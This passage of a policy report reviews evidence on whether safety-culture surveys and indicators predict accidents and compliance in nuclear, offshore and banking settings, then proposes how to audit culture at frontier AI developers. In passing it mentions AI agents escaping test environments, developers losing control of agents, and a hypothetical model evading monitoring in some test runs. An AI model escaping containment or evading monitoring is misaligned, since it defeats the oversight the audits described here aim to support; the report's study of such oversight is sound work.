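| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (weak) |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (weak) | −0.31 |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01 (weak) | −0.25 (weak) |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so plants with better scores tended to perform better. But only three measures correlated significantly with the scores in both years: unplanned shutdowns, problems with finding and fixing faults, and chemical impurities. The 2010 figures cover the whole year, including months before the survey, so only the 2011 figures test whether the survey predicts later performance. In 2011, survey scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in shutdowns and 20% of the variation in impurities.

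Results for single topics were less stable. In 2010, sites where employees thought well of their training had fewer unplanned shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.46, but the correlation was only −0.09 the following year. Questions about personal responsibility were nearly useless, because almost everyone agreed that they were responsible for safety.

Some of these measures also depend partly on opinion, as the survey does. Employees who complain in a questionnaire may be the same ones who complain to the NRC, and inspectors use judgement when they assign a cause to a finding. Shutdowns and lost power are better evidence because they depend less on opinion.

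An earlier review for the NRC had found more evidence linking culture to safe operation in chemical plants than in nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues added to the evidence on nuclear plants, but they did not test whether the survey improved on what the NRC already knew from the plants' 2010 results, a comparison a regulator would most want to see before paying for a survey. They also warn that a single survey can't establish cause.

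### Gas leaks and aircraft accidents

On an oil or gas platform, a leak can start a fire or an explosion. *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry* (Vinnem, 2012) mentions several leaks in the previous ten years that could have been catastrophic. Leaks are therefore closer to disasters than minor injuries such as twisted ankles are, and they happen often enough to be counted.

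Kongsvik and colleagues, in *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), used a survey of 2,188 people at an oil and gas company with 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the next 12 months. This is one of the more relevant studies for a regulator worried about disasters, because the survey preceded the leaks and the leaks were dangerous technical failures. Its main weakness is that it covers only 28 installations, so a few leaks at one or two of them could change the result.

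Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, also found significant correlations between climate and leaks, using Norwegian national data and a questionnaire for all offshore employees. Earlier attempts to find root causes in such data had been inconclusive. When researchers analyse the same data in several ways, one analysis may succeed by luck, so the result would be more convincing if it were repeated with new data. An older study of 13 installations found correlations in the expected direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

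The US Navy can compare more units, because it has many squadrons and records their accidents under common rules. In 2006 Desai, Roberts and Ciavarelli reported that squadrons which had recently had minor or moderately serious accidents went on to score better on safety climate, but they found no such effect for major accidents. A squadron may respond to a small accident by making real improvements, which its members then notice. The finding for smaller accidents is the opposite of the pattern that Beus and colleagues found for injuries, and it means a good score could reflect a recent accident.

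### A good survey before a blowout

In November 2004 gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian platform in the North Sea, and rose through the water around it. The gas did not ignite, but it could have destroyed the platform. A safety culture survey taken before the blowout had produced favourable results. Investigators afterwards described a much worse culture.

Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, compared the two accounts in a 2009 article. He argued that if poor culture contributed to the blowout, a survey that measured culture should have shown the weakness. The survey did not, so he doubted that such surveys could predict major accidents. Schein's underlying assumptions suggest why a survey might fail, since people who have all taken a shortcut for years no longer see it as a shortcut.

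Defenders of culture assessment usually reply that a survey is only one of several methods. Morrow and colleagues say this of their own survey, and the NRC's assessors always combine methods. The reply is reasonable, but defenders who make it concede Antonsen's main point about surveys and assume that the other methods would have worked. The investigators at Snorre Alpha used more than a questionnaire, but they had hindsight, so nobody can tell whether the same interviews a year earlier would have produced equally bleak findings.

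One platform also can't disprove a correlation, because when the relationship is this weak, some workplaces with good scores will still have accidents. But the case does show that a good survey is not enough to declare a site safe, and a regulator who cancelled an inspection because of one would be making a serious mistake.

### From injuries to disasters

The finding about managers is the most likely to apply to disasters as well as injuries. Employees learn what their managers care about by watching what happens when safety delays work or costs money, and they probably apply the lesson to maintaining a gas valve as well as to wearing a hard hat. The offshore and nuclear results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

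BP's refineries showed that an organisation's injury record is a poor guide to its risk of disaster. At the American nuclear sites, the overall survey score had a clear relationship with unplanned shutdowns, but not with staff injuries in either year. An auditor checking her findings against later events should therefore choose events that could escalate into the disaster she is worried about.

Employees also get less feedback about disasters. They see minor injuries fairly often and can adjust their opinion of the workplace, but a plant can run for 20 years with a dangerous habit and no explosion. Its employees may then sincerely report that it is safe, so complacency could raise the survey score. Average scores are also more likely to mislead about disasters, because a disaster may depend on six engineers in a workforce of 2,000.

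Even a very good survey would miss most disasters. Suppose 100 sites each average one disaster per 1,000 years, and a survey correctly identifies ten with three times the average risk. Those ten would have only about 30% of the disasters. All 100 sites together would have roughly one disaster a decade, so a regulator would need about a century to see ten disasters and begin to judge whether the survey worked.

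There are far fewer than 100 frontier AI developers, so comparing them would show very little. But each has many teams, so researchers could survey the teams and then count how often each team's AI agents escaped from a test environment over the next six months. As with OpenAI's count of lost agents, they would have to allow for differences in testing and record-keeping.

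## Do culture assessments predict compliance?

People break rules far more often than they cause disasters, so compliance should be easier to study than accidents. But researchers can count only the violations that somebody noticed and recorded, and a company's culture can affect that number.

Companies with signs of a weak culture tend to have more trouble with regulators later. American nuclear plants with the most signs were about twice as likely as others to decline the following year, though more than half of them didn't. Evidence like this can help a regulator decide where to look, but it's too weak to show that a particular company will break the law.

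### Three ways to measure compliance

Suppose a law requires AI developers to report every case in which they lose control of an agent. A researcher could measure a developer's compliance by asking employees whether they report such cases, having inspectors compare the developer's logs with its reports, or counting the fines it has paid.

Employees know about cases that nobody else saw, but many will claim to follow the rules whether or not they do. This weakens the evidence for the link that Christian and colleagues found between safety climate and safe behaviour, which includes following safety rules. Similarly, *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* gives early results from a questionnaire in 113 business units at three large banks. Units with a better risk culture and sound risk processes had more of the behaviour that banks want from staff and less of the behaviour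 they don't. To the extent that the same people described both the culture and the behaviour, the link will look stronger than it is. A more useful result for auditors is that culture varied between units of the same bank, while staff in 95% of the units agreed about their own unit's culture.

Inspectors' findings depend less on what employees are willing to admit, but they also depend on how long the inspectors stay and what they choose to record.

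Enforcement records are the easiest evidence of compliance to obtain, but they are also the hardest to interpret. A fine appears in them only if someone detected the breach, the regulator chose to pursue it, and the company lost or settled. A developer with no fines may be honest, or its regulator may have too few staff to detect breaches. The size of a penalty also depends on what the regulator learned. Compliance Week's *Study whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* describes research on financial misreporting in the United States, in which penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when whistleblowers helped. Whistleblowers may come forward more often in the worst cases, which would explain part of the difference. But ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that they often help after an investigation has already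 begun. An insider can then show investigators where to look. Two companies that did the same thing may therefore have very different records because only one had an employee willing to talk.

Uneven detection of violations can distort research on culture in either direction. If employees are too frightened to talk to a regulator, their company may have a clean record because of its bad culture. If a regulator already distrusts a company's culture, it will probably search harder there and find more violations, which makes culture look like a better predictor than it is.

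### What the NRC concluded about its own programme

The most detailed test by a regulator is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of how it oversees culture at reactors (McKenna 2023, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*). Using data from 2007 to 2021, a team of NRC staff read inspection reports and employees' allegations, studied individual plants, and compared signs of weak culture with what happened the next year.

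The team rated the programme separately for plants in different columns of the Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to decide how closely to watch each plant.

| Plants | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Column 4 (worst results still allowed to operate) | Highly effective | None of the five plants assessed since 2006 had returned to column 3 or 4 |
| Column 3 | Mostly effective | Closer review of culture helped, but a 2015 rule change meant that it could start too late |
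| Columns 1 and 2 (best results) | Partially effective | Inspectors noticed signs of weak culture but couldn't always get companies to act |

The top rating is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plant enters column 4 when its results are at their worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the NRC does. There were also only five plants, and two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, had closed permanently by 2019 and could not get worse again. The NRC was also doing much more at these plants than assessing their culture. The team's evidence does show that the assessments explained in detail what had gone wrong, including some causes the companies had missed.

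The cases from column 3 are more informative because the plants had different outcomes. Two entered the column in 2008, after the NRC had declared problems in their culture. Inspectors did not evaluate the culture themselves because they decided that the companies had correctly identified the cultural causes. Both plants were back in column 3 in 2010, and by 2011 one was in column 4 and the other was under the NRC's special oversight for troubled plants that have shut down. Two other plants entered column 3 in 2010 and 2012 with no earlier signs of a persistently weak culture. Both recovered, and neither went beyond column 2 in the following ten years.

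This is what one would expect if culture gave an early warning. But the team chose these examples knowing how they ended, and four plants can't show how often the warning would have been wrong.

In 2015 the NRC began requiring three White findings in one area, instead of two, to move a plant to column 3. Two plants that would have met the old threshold stayed in column 2, where inspectors only checked that the company had considered culture. Both had unusually many findings that inspectors blamed on human performance. One of them had three White results in the same area within four years, followed by a more serious Yellow one. The team thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented this.

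Some NRC staff and managers disagreed and thought a plant should need worse results before the NRC increased any of its oversight, including of culture. There was some evidence for their view from Duane Arnold and Point Beach, two plants that entered column 3 under the old threshold in 2013. Neither plant had significant weaknesses in its culture or declined seriously afterwards, so the old threshold also sent inspectors to plants that didn't need them.

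### Twice the risk, but few of the declines

The team's statistical analysis covered plants in column 1, where an early warning would be most valuable. It counted how often inspectors had tagged a plant's findings with each group of causes, and how many allegations employees had made. It then checked whether plants with unusually high counts were more likely to have a serious event or need closer oversight the next year. For several combinations, these plants had about double the risk.

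The clearest results were for tags and movement in the Action Matrix:

| Findings with this tag in one year | Share of plants that left column 1 the next year |
|---|---|
| Human performance: 14 or more | 42% |
| Human performance: fewer than 14 | 18% |
| Finding and fixing problems: 6 or more | 43% |
| Finding and fixing problems: fewer than 6 | 17% |

The cut-offs of 14 and six picked out roughly the worst tenth of plants. If exactly a tenth had 14 or more human performance tags, that cut-off would have flagged only about 21% of the plants that later declined, along with about 7% of those that didn't. Most declines happened at plants with fewer than 14 tags, because there were so many more of those plants.

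The tags also may not measure culture. Inspectors tagged about 80% of Green findings every year, so the number of tags a plant received mostly reflected its number of findings. The results may show only that plants with many small problems are more likely to have a big one. The team could have tested this by comparing plants that had the same number of findings but different shares of them tagged. The NRC relies on full assessments, not tags, to judge a plant's culture, and it hasn't done enough of them at healthy plants to test whether they predict anything.

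The number of findings also depends on how the NRC screens them. Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the agency changed its screening. So most of the cases where a plant reached 14 tags in a year probably date from before the change, when serious findings were also more common everywhere. Comparing plants only with others in the same year, instead of using a fixed cut-off of 14, would avoid this problem.

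NRC inspectors also produced both the culture warnings and much of the outcome data. The team found a hint that this matters in special inspections, which the NRC can order after an event. Plants with the most tags or allegations weren't the most likely to get one. The team suggested that managers who knew about a plant's weak culture might be more willing to send inspectors in borderline cases. If so, culture would appear to predict special inspections partly because NRC managers considered it when ordering them.

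A 2014 NRC review found no correlation between the culture problems the agency formally declared and plants' later results. This conflicts less with the 2023 figures than it seems to, because the NRC declared a problem only after considering whether the company could fix it. Also, if a declaration prompts a company to reform and its results stay good, the warning will look like a false alarm in the statistics.

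The team's interviews and case studies suggest that the main failure was in acting on known problems, not in predicting them. At one plant that reached column 4, the NRC had repeatedly raised long-standing cultural problems and used every option the programme allowed, but it couldn't make the company act, and there was no lasting improvement.

### The assessment the NRC turned down

One of several remedies the team proposed was a routine culture assessment at every plant every two or three years, with more or less work depending on the signs. Four or five people would spend a week on site, which the team estimated would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. This seems low, since four people working a normal week would put in about 160 hours, though some of them could be trainees. At 80 hours every two years, the assessments would add only about 3% to the 1,245 hours of routine inspection a year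 that NRC staff later proposed for a typical two-reactor plant.

The team's leader also managed the NRC's safety culture programme, so she had some reason to favour expanding it. But she had as much reason to rate the programme highly, and the team still called its early warnings only partially effective.

Felts (2023), who headed the division that oversees reactors, rejected the routine assessment in *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* because it appeared to go against the commissioners' 2004 decision. He also rejected a new option for independent culture evaluations in column 2 because he considered existing procedures sufficient. He accepted better training and more discussion of culture between NRC managers and companies, and backed a broader version of the procedure for checking whether employees feel free to raise concerns. A regional head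 could authorise this version if inspectors came across a cultural problem during other work.

These improvements were cheap, but an inspector had to notice the problem first. Routine assessments would have produced evidence from plants where nobody suspected a problem, which researchers need in order to learn how often assessments raise false alarms.

The 2023 analysis will be hard to repeat. In 2026 the NRC approved revisions to reactor oversight that *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) calls the most substantial since 2000. The changes include reducing inspection and raising the threshold for recording a finding, so a plant could drop from 14 tags to four even if nobody there behaved differently.

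### Measuring banks without asking their staff

A regulator could also judge culture from records it already holds. In *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021) summarise a Bank of England staff paper that does this for 150 British banks and building societies. They consider surveys and interviews unreliable, because staff may want to make a good impression or may no longer notice what is odd about their own firm.

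The researchers chose 20 indicators from six sources. The indicators include how promptly and accurately a bank sends data to the Bank of England, what customers complain about, how much internal fraud it suffers and how many whistleblowers contact the regulator. The researchers put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 and took a simple average. They compared each bank's score with its risk of insolvency two years later, allowing for differences in size and finances. An improvement of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average bank to one with a better culture than five in six, was associated with a 25% lower risk.

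That effect is substantial, and the two-year gap would give supervisors time to act. But the outcome measured is insolvency, and a bank can follow every rule and still fail. *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2023) found that banks with aggressively competitive cultures approved more loans, lent to weaker borrowers, attached fewer conditions and lost more money, none of which is necessarily illegal.

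The culture score also overlaps with what it is supposed to predict. Two of its components are how risky a bank's assets are compared with its peers' and how much extra capital supervisors have made it hold. Both partly reflect the bank's risk of insolvency. The researchers used two statistical methods to check whether risk was shaping culture instead of the reverse, and they believe culture does affect risk. A more convincing test would leave those two components out of the score.

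Averaging 20 indicators may also hide differences between groups within a bank. Reader and Gillespie (2023) later found, in *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, that indicators tended to group by source. They think this is because each source reflects the habits of a different set of people, such as employees or managers. A bank whose compliance office files perfect data while its sales staff mislead customers could get a middling score that describes neither group.

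Suss and colleagues warn that banks might manipulate the indicators if they knew which ones supervisors were watching. Late filing is especially easy to fix without changing anything else. The indicators would probably work best in the first year or two, before companies learned what they were.

### Employee reviews and later penalties

*Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) tested whether employees' anonymous reviews of their employers on Glassdoor could predict misconduct. Its misconduct records came from Violation Tracker, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of enforcement cases.

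Campbell and Shang found words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later committed violations than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined these words into an index and tested it on data they had not used to build it. The index improved predictions even after they allowed for a company's size, financial results, press coverage, industry and previous violations. It was most useful over longer periods and for companies with little history of misconduct, which regulators know least about. Their summary doesn't give the size of the improvement, so a regulator couldn't tell from it how many offenders the index would identify.

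Some of the words, such as "hostile", "harass" and "favoritism", are easy to understand, but the list also includes "compliance", "strict" and "meritocracy". Employees might write "strict" because their managers enforce safety rules or impossible sales targets. The index can't distinguish between the two, and a regulator could hardly ask a company to explain why its staff use the word.

The index's larger weakness is that it predicts enforcement, not necessarily violations. Employees angry enough to write a bad review may also be more likely to contact a regulator, so their company would get caught more often without breaking more rules. The index also rose before employees filed whistleblower complaints, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the researchers'.

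Two other teams found similar patterns in accounting. In *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017) used 14,282 yearly observations of companies and found a higher risk of misleading accounts where employees were less satisfied. In *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting*, they write that the link was stronger at companies whose boards were less independent. In *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, Makridis and Zhou found that employees likely to have inside knowledge lowered their ratings during the years of the misconduct.

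That last result changes how to interpret the others. If employees rate a company poorly because they have seen fraud, their reviews reflect misconduct that has already begun. This information would be useful to regulators, but it doesn't show that a bad culture came before the misconduct.

Reviews would probably work less well for frontier AI developers. There are only a few such companies, and most of their reviews may come from people with no part in safety decisions. Senior researchers may also own valuable shares, which gives them a reason to keep their complaints to themselves.

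### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that employees had made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and cheaper lawsuits, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

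The two researchers gave figures for an earlier version of the study in a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements the next year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The one-year difference in lawsuits is small, about one fewer for a company facing 25.

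Stubben and Welch's explanation is that every company has problems, and reports let managers deal with them early. They found no sign that active hotlines led to more complaints to regulators. But the companies that use their hotlines least also tend to grow fast and have weaker governance and financial controls, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*. Such companies might attract more lawsuits regardless of how their employees complained. The data also came from a single hotline seller, so the study doesn't compare companies with and without hotlines.

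The finding still gives auditors a reason to ask questions when a company has very few reports, because employees may be avoiding the reporting system, as Boeing's employees avoided Speak Up. It also suggests that a regulator should be careful about combining different kinds of complaint. Suss and colleagues used whistleblowers' contacts with the regulator to judge a bank's integrity. Many such contacts are presumably a bad sign, because employees often go outside the company only after managers have ignored them. An employee who reports to a manager, by contrast, may still expect an answer.

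Regulators shouldn't reward companies for the number of reports, however. A company could easily raise its total by encouraging minor complaints, such as ones about parking. An auditor would learn more by picking 20 serious reports and finding out what happened to each.

### Ten audited developers

None of these studies tested whether culture assessments predict compliance by frontier AI developers, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that has. Any figure for the accuracy of such an audit is therefore a guess. We can still work out what a fairly accurate audit could achieve, because much depends on how few developers there are and how many of them will break the rules.

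As a hypothetical example, suppose a government audits ten developers, two of which will commit a serious breach in the next few years. If the audit flags 70% of offenders and clears 70% of the others, it will flag an average of 1.4 offenders and 2.4 other companies, so about 37% of its 3.8 flags will be correct.

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. Each row has two offenders among ten developers unless it gives another number.

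| Assumption | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, clears 70% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 37% |
| Catches 90%, clears 90% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Catches 70%, clears 70%, one offender | 0.7 | 2.7 | 21% |
| Catches 70%, clears 70%, five offenders | 3.5 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Catches 21%, clears 93%, like the NRC's human performance tags | 0.42 | 0.56 | 43% |
| Tosses a coin | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20% |

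Even an audit that is right 90% of the time would wrongly flag almost one company on average. If serious breaches are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be wrong, even if the audit is just as accurate. An audit as selective as the NRC's tags would flag only about one company and usually miss both offenders.

The 70% audit is still useful for deciding whom to inspect. A flagged company has a 37% chance of being an offender, compared with about 10% for a cleared one. On average, inspectors who visited only the flagged companies would examine fewer than four of the ten and reach 1.4 of the two offenders. If they correctly identified 90% of the offenders they examined and cleared 90% of the other companies, about 84% of the companies still under suspicion would be offenders. This assumes that the inspections don't repeat the audit's mistakes, so they should use different evidence, such as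 logs and release records, instead of another round of interviews.

A closer look takes up some of an innocent company's staff time and might delay a project. A large fine or a ban on releasing models would do far more harm, and if the government relied on the 70% audit to impose these penalties, it would punish an average of 2.4 innocent companies along with 1.4 offenders. It would have only about a 6% chance of clearing all eight innocent companies. The offenders in this example also haven't broken the law yet, and some might not if someone warned them in time.

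If a culture assessment raises concerns, a regulator could reasonably ask for more documents, interview more people or test whether the developer reports its incidents. If the regulator then finds an unreported loss of control, it can penalise the developer for failing to report it, without having to prove anything about the developer's culture.

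## What should an audit of an AI company examine, and how?

A regulator who uses a culture audit to decide where to look next needs findings about particular decisions and groups of people, because a score such as 3.8 out of 5 doesn't show her what to investigate. There doesn't seem to be a complete published method for auditing safety culture at AI companies, but auditors could build one from proposals for auditing these companies in general and from methods that nuclear regulators already use.

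### What existing proposals cover

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for independent auditors to use confidential information to check AI developers' claims about safety and security. They would assess the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Governance includes safety culture, because knowing who wrote a document and what incentives they had helps an auditor decide how far to trust it. If staff mention in interviews that people cut corners in one area, the auditor also has a reason to test the technical safeguards there.

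The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident the auditor can be in her conclusions. The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Evidence about people and decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Interviews with key staff about structure and reporting lines, and the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 |
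| 2 (moderate) | Months | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, plus release checklists and decision records | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Interviews with anyone relevant, continuous access to internal messages about safety and security, and a culture assessment across departments | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Interviews and inspections at short notice, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing | Several million dollars a year |

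Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They list a culture assessment only at level 3, which they thought might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. But many of the obstacles to level 3 are technical, such as the need for cryptographic proof of how a company trained its models. A culture assessment doesn't depend on overcoming them, so there is little reason to delay one until level 3 is possible.

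*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers more specific criteria for culture: what leaders say about risk, how risk affects daily decisions, and whether people feel able to speak up. Speaking up matters particularly at AI developers because staff may discover a new danger by accident and be several levels below anyone with the authority to act on it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) built on these criteria to score the published safety policies of 12 companies. Ten scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to proceed with a model. But seven scored 10% or less on whether anyone's job is to challenge management's decisions, and eight scored 10% or less for risk culture. Nvidia scored highest for risk culture, at 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored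 90% for speaking up. Anthropic had promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge of that policy.

These scores measure promises, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor can use the promises as a checklist, for example by asking Nvidia what went wrong in its last drill or asking Anthropic what happened to the last five anonymous reports. But she shouldn't just count drills and reporting channels. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install, because culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate. For example, a company can have a reporting channel that everyone considers disloyal to use.

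### Six subjects

An audit could cover the following six subjects. They combine the proposals above with the practice of other regulators, so no regulator has tested them as a set.

| Subject | Question | Evidence | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run or release | Who can stop one, and when did someone last do it? | Approval records, logs of paused runs, interviews | Someone outside the product team stopped a run and kept her authority | The person who can stop a release is also responsible for the launch date |
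| Test results near a deadline | Does a bad result count for less when the launch is close? | Dates of tests, approvals and changes to pass marks | The team keeps the pass mark it set earlier, or delays | The pass mark changes after a bad result, with no written reason |
| People who raise concerns | What happened to them over the following year? | Reports of concerns, later pay and assignments, exit interviews | They got an answer, and their careers look like their colleagues' | They lost projects, or managers closed the report without replying |
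| Learning from incidents | Did the company's correction work? | Incident reports, later incidents with the same cause | People report their own mistakes, and repeats become rarer | The same cause returns after each "lesson learned" |
| Candour with outsiders | Did evaluators and officials learn what staff knew? | Internal results compared with what the company sent out | Staff volunteer an awkward result | An answer is literally true but omits the result that mattered |
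| Pay and promotion | Who gets ahead? | Bonus criteria, promotion files, performance reviews | Someone who delayed a launch for a good reason is promoted on time | The largest bonuses depend only on shipping |

On the first subject, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the authority to halt should be structurally independent of the authority to ship. Normalization of deviance means that people come to accept departures from a rule as normal. An auditor can check independence by asking who sets the pay of the person with the power to halt, and who can overrule her. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed risks, but the company's leaders could make decisions without it. This isn't damning, because someone has to make the final decision, but the auditor would want to know how often the leaders had gone ahead without the group, and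 why.

Changes to tests are hard to judge because many are legitimate. Suppose a company decides to release a model only if it gives dangerous help in fewer than 5% of test conversations. The first result is 7%, but the team then finds a flaw in the test, corrects it and gets 4%. The flaw may have been real, so the auditor should also look at tests that the model passed the first time. If the team looks for flaws only after bad results, its errors will tend to favour release even if every correction is honest.

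The third subject involves small numbers. Suppose 30 people raised serious concerns and nine of them left within a year, at a company that loses 15% of its staff annually. At that rate, four or five would be expected to leave, and chance alone would produce nine or more only about 3% of the time. The auditor should therefore find out why the nine left. Some may have been unhappy before they raised concerns.

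Pay can encourage employees to look for hazards. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), interviewees described bonuses for employees who had submitted reports of hazards that were later identified. Such bonuses might also lead employees to list every hazard they can imagine. One consultant in the same study complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer staff. An auditor can check for this by asking which hazard analysis last led to a change in a product.

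### Tracing real decisions

The auditor should start with records, because people wrote most of them before they knew about the audit. She asks for a list of every major training run, release and security exception in the past 18 months and picks two or three to study. She should include one decision that people disputed and choose at least one other at random, since disputed decisions may be unusual.

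For each decision, the auditor builds a timeline of who knew what and when. For example, a tester might record on 2 May that a model evaded monitoring in three of 40 runs. A summary for managers on 5 May might mention "isolated monitoring issues", and a committee might approve the release on 9 May without discussing them. The timeline would show that the warning became vaguer before it reached managers, but not whether someone softened it deliberately or just wanted a shorter summary.

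Tracing gives the best evidence of what the company did when safety and speed conflicted. It gives much weaker evidence of what was never recorded, such as a delay that nobody proposed because everyone knew it would be rejected.

Rapid reorganisation makes tracing a decision harder. By the time of the audit, the team that tested the model may have split in two and its manager may have left. The auditor should work from a list of who held each role on the day of the decision, and look for those people wherever they are now. Former employees may refuse to talk or may have a grievance. If a team no longer exists, the auditor should address findings about it to the executive who took over its work, because otherwise there may be nobody to answer for them.

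### Interviews with people the auditor chooses

Auditors can use interviews to learn why a warning became vague and what people expected to happen if they objected. The value of the interviews depends heavily on who takes part. *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (Shaw, 2021) describes how inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator invite particular employees instead of asking for volunteers, because people who don't volunteer often hold the views that inspectors most need to hear. The inspectors continue until further interviews produce no new findings.

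An auditor of an AI company should interview everyone who played an important part in the decisions she traced, to discover problems, and then a random selection of people from each department, to learn how common those problems are. To stop managers from hand-picking people, she should draw the names herself from the payroll, after checking it against the list of people with accounts on the company's systems. Interviews about sensitive subjects should be voluntary, so she can't prevent refusals, but she can record how many people refuse in each team and look harder at other evidence about any team where most do.

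Managers can also coach employees on what to tell auditors. ScottMadden (2013), a consultancy, describes helping an American nuclear plant prepare for an NRC inspection with a communications strategy built around "key messages". The NRC closed the original issue and praised the plant's safety culture, including staff's participation in focus groups. This is the consultancy's own account, and the plant may have improved. But an inspector who heard the same message from 20 employees couldn't easily tell whether they believed it or had been coached to say it.

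The best protection is to ask about events instead of opinions, as the Dutch bank supervisors do. If the auditor asks "When did a test result last worry you, and whom did you tell?", she can check the answer against the records. She can also request the records of ten decisions without revealing which three she is studying, and ask for any briefing the company gave interviewees. The company may still guess the three from her questions once interviews begin, so she should finish the interviews quickly.

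Group discussions help auditors learn what colleagues take for granted. Shaw recommends groups of people at the same grade, who may be more honest without a manager present. At one nuclear site, inspectors noticed that people called workers "the blue hats" and managers "the white hats", after their helmet colours. The inspectors reported an "us and them" relationship as a key finding. AI companies may have similar divisions. In the 2022 study of hazard analysis, a systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from a safety team they didn't consider "technical enough". Groups are a poor place to ask about retaliation, however, because the auditor can't stop participants from repeating what they hear.

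### Watching meetings

The auditor could attend meetings where staff review test results, approve releases or discuss incidents. She would note who brings bad news, whether anyone asks a follow-up question, and whether the discussion changes the plan. Two auditors should attend separately chosen meetings in the same department, as the NRC's *Inspection Manual* recommends.

An auditor who observes meetings can see relationships that staff may not think to mention, such as a testing team that stops talking whenever a particular executive joins. Because staff may behave better with an auditor in the room, she should compare these meetings with recordings and comments on shared documents from before the audit. If five people objected to a release plan in the earlier comments and nobody objects in front of her, the comments are better evidence of how they normally work.

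### A confidential survey

A survey reaches people the auditor will never meet and shows whether a view is common. It measures safety climate, so she should use it mainly to find differences between departments.

An audit needs more than general questions about openness. *Safety First* (2026) uses 11 questions to measure psychological safety, or roughly how comfortable people feel taking risks with colleagues. One is whether people feel safe offering ideas that aren't fully formed. An engineer could strongly agree that she does and still be afraid to delay a release her manager has promised to customers.

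Auditors may learn more by asking what the company gives up for safety. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) includes scales for dissent and for "costly ethical enforcement". Answers varied more on enforcement (standard deviation 1.44) than on dissent (0.90), though this might only mean that people understood the questions differently. The questionnaire is about leadership and is not an audit tool, but an auditor could write her own items, such as "In the past year, my team delayed work because a safety test was incomplete".

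The way an auditor sends out a survey can distort its results. *When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a cybersecurity culture assessment at the researchers' own company, the Norwegian assurance firm DNV. In one country 67% of the people invited answered the survey, but in another only 30% did, probably because staff there had a rule against links in emails and some mistook the invitation for a phishing attack. The most careful employees may therefore have been the least likely to answer. AI companies also train staff to distrust strange links, so the auditor should have the company announce the survey on its internal website and let staff open it from there. The DNV researchers also copied senior country managers into the invitations to encourage people to respond. An auditor should not do this, because it might make people doubt that their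 answers are confidential.

If the results of a culture survey have consequences, managers will try to improve the score. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem about audits generally, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that people given a measure as a target work on the measure instead of what it represents. For example, a manager might remind staff before the survey that bad results could delay a launch and reduce the value of their shares. Regulators should therefore set no pass mark, and the auditor should change some questions each time. She still needs to repeat a few so that she can compare results between audits, and managers will learn those.

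Employees in small teams may fear that managers will recognise their answers. The auditor can combine small teams so that every reported group has at least ten answers, much as the NRC suggests combining departments that are too small for separate focus groups. She must also check that nobody can work out a small team's result by subtracting one published figure from another.

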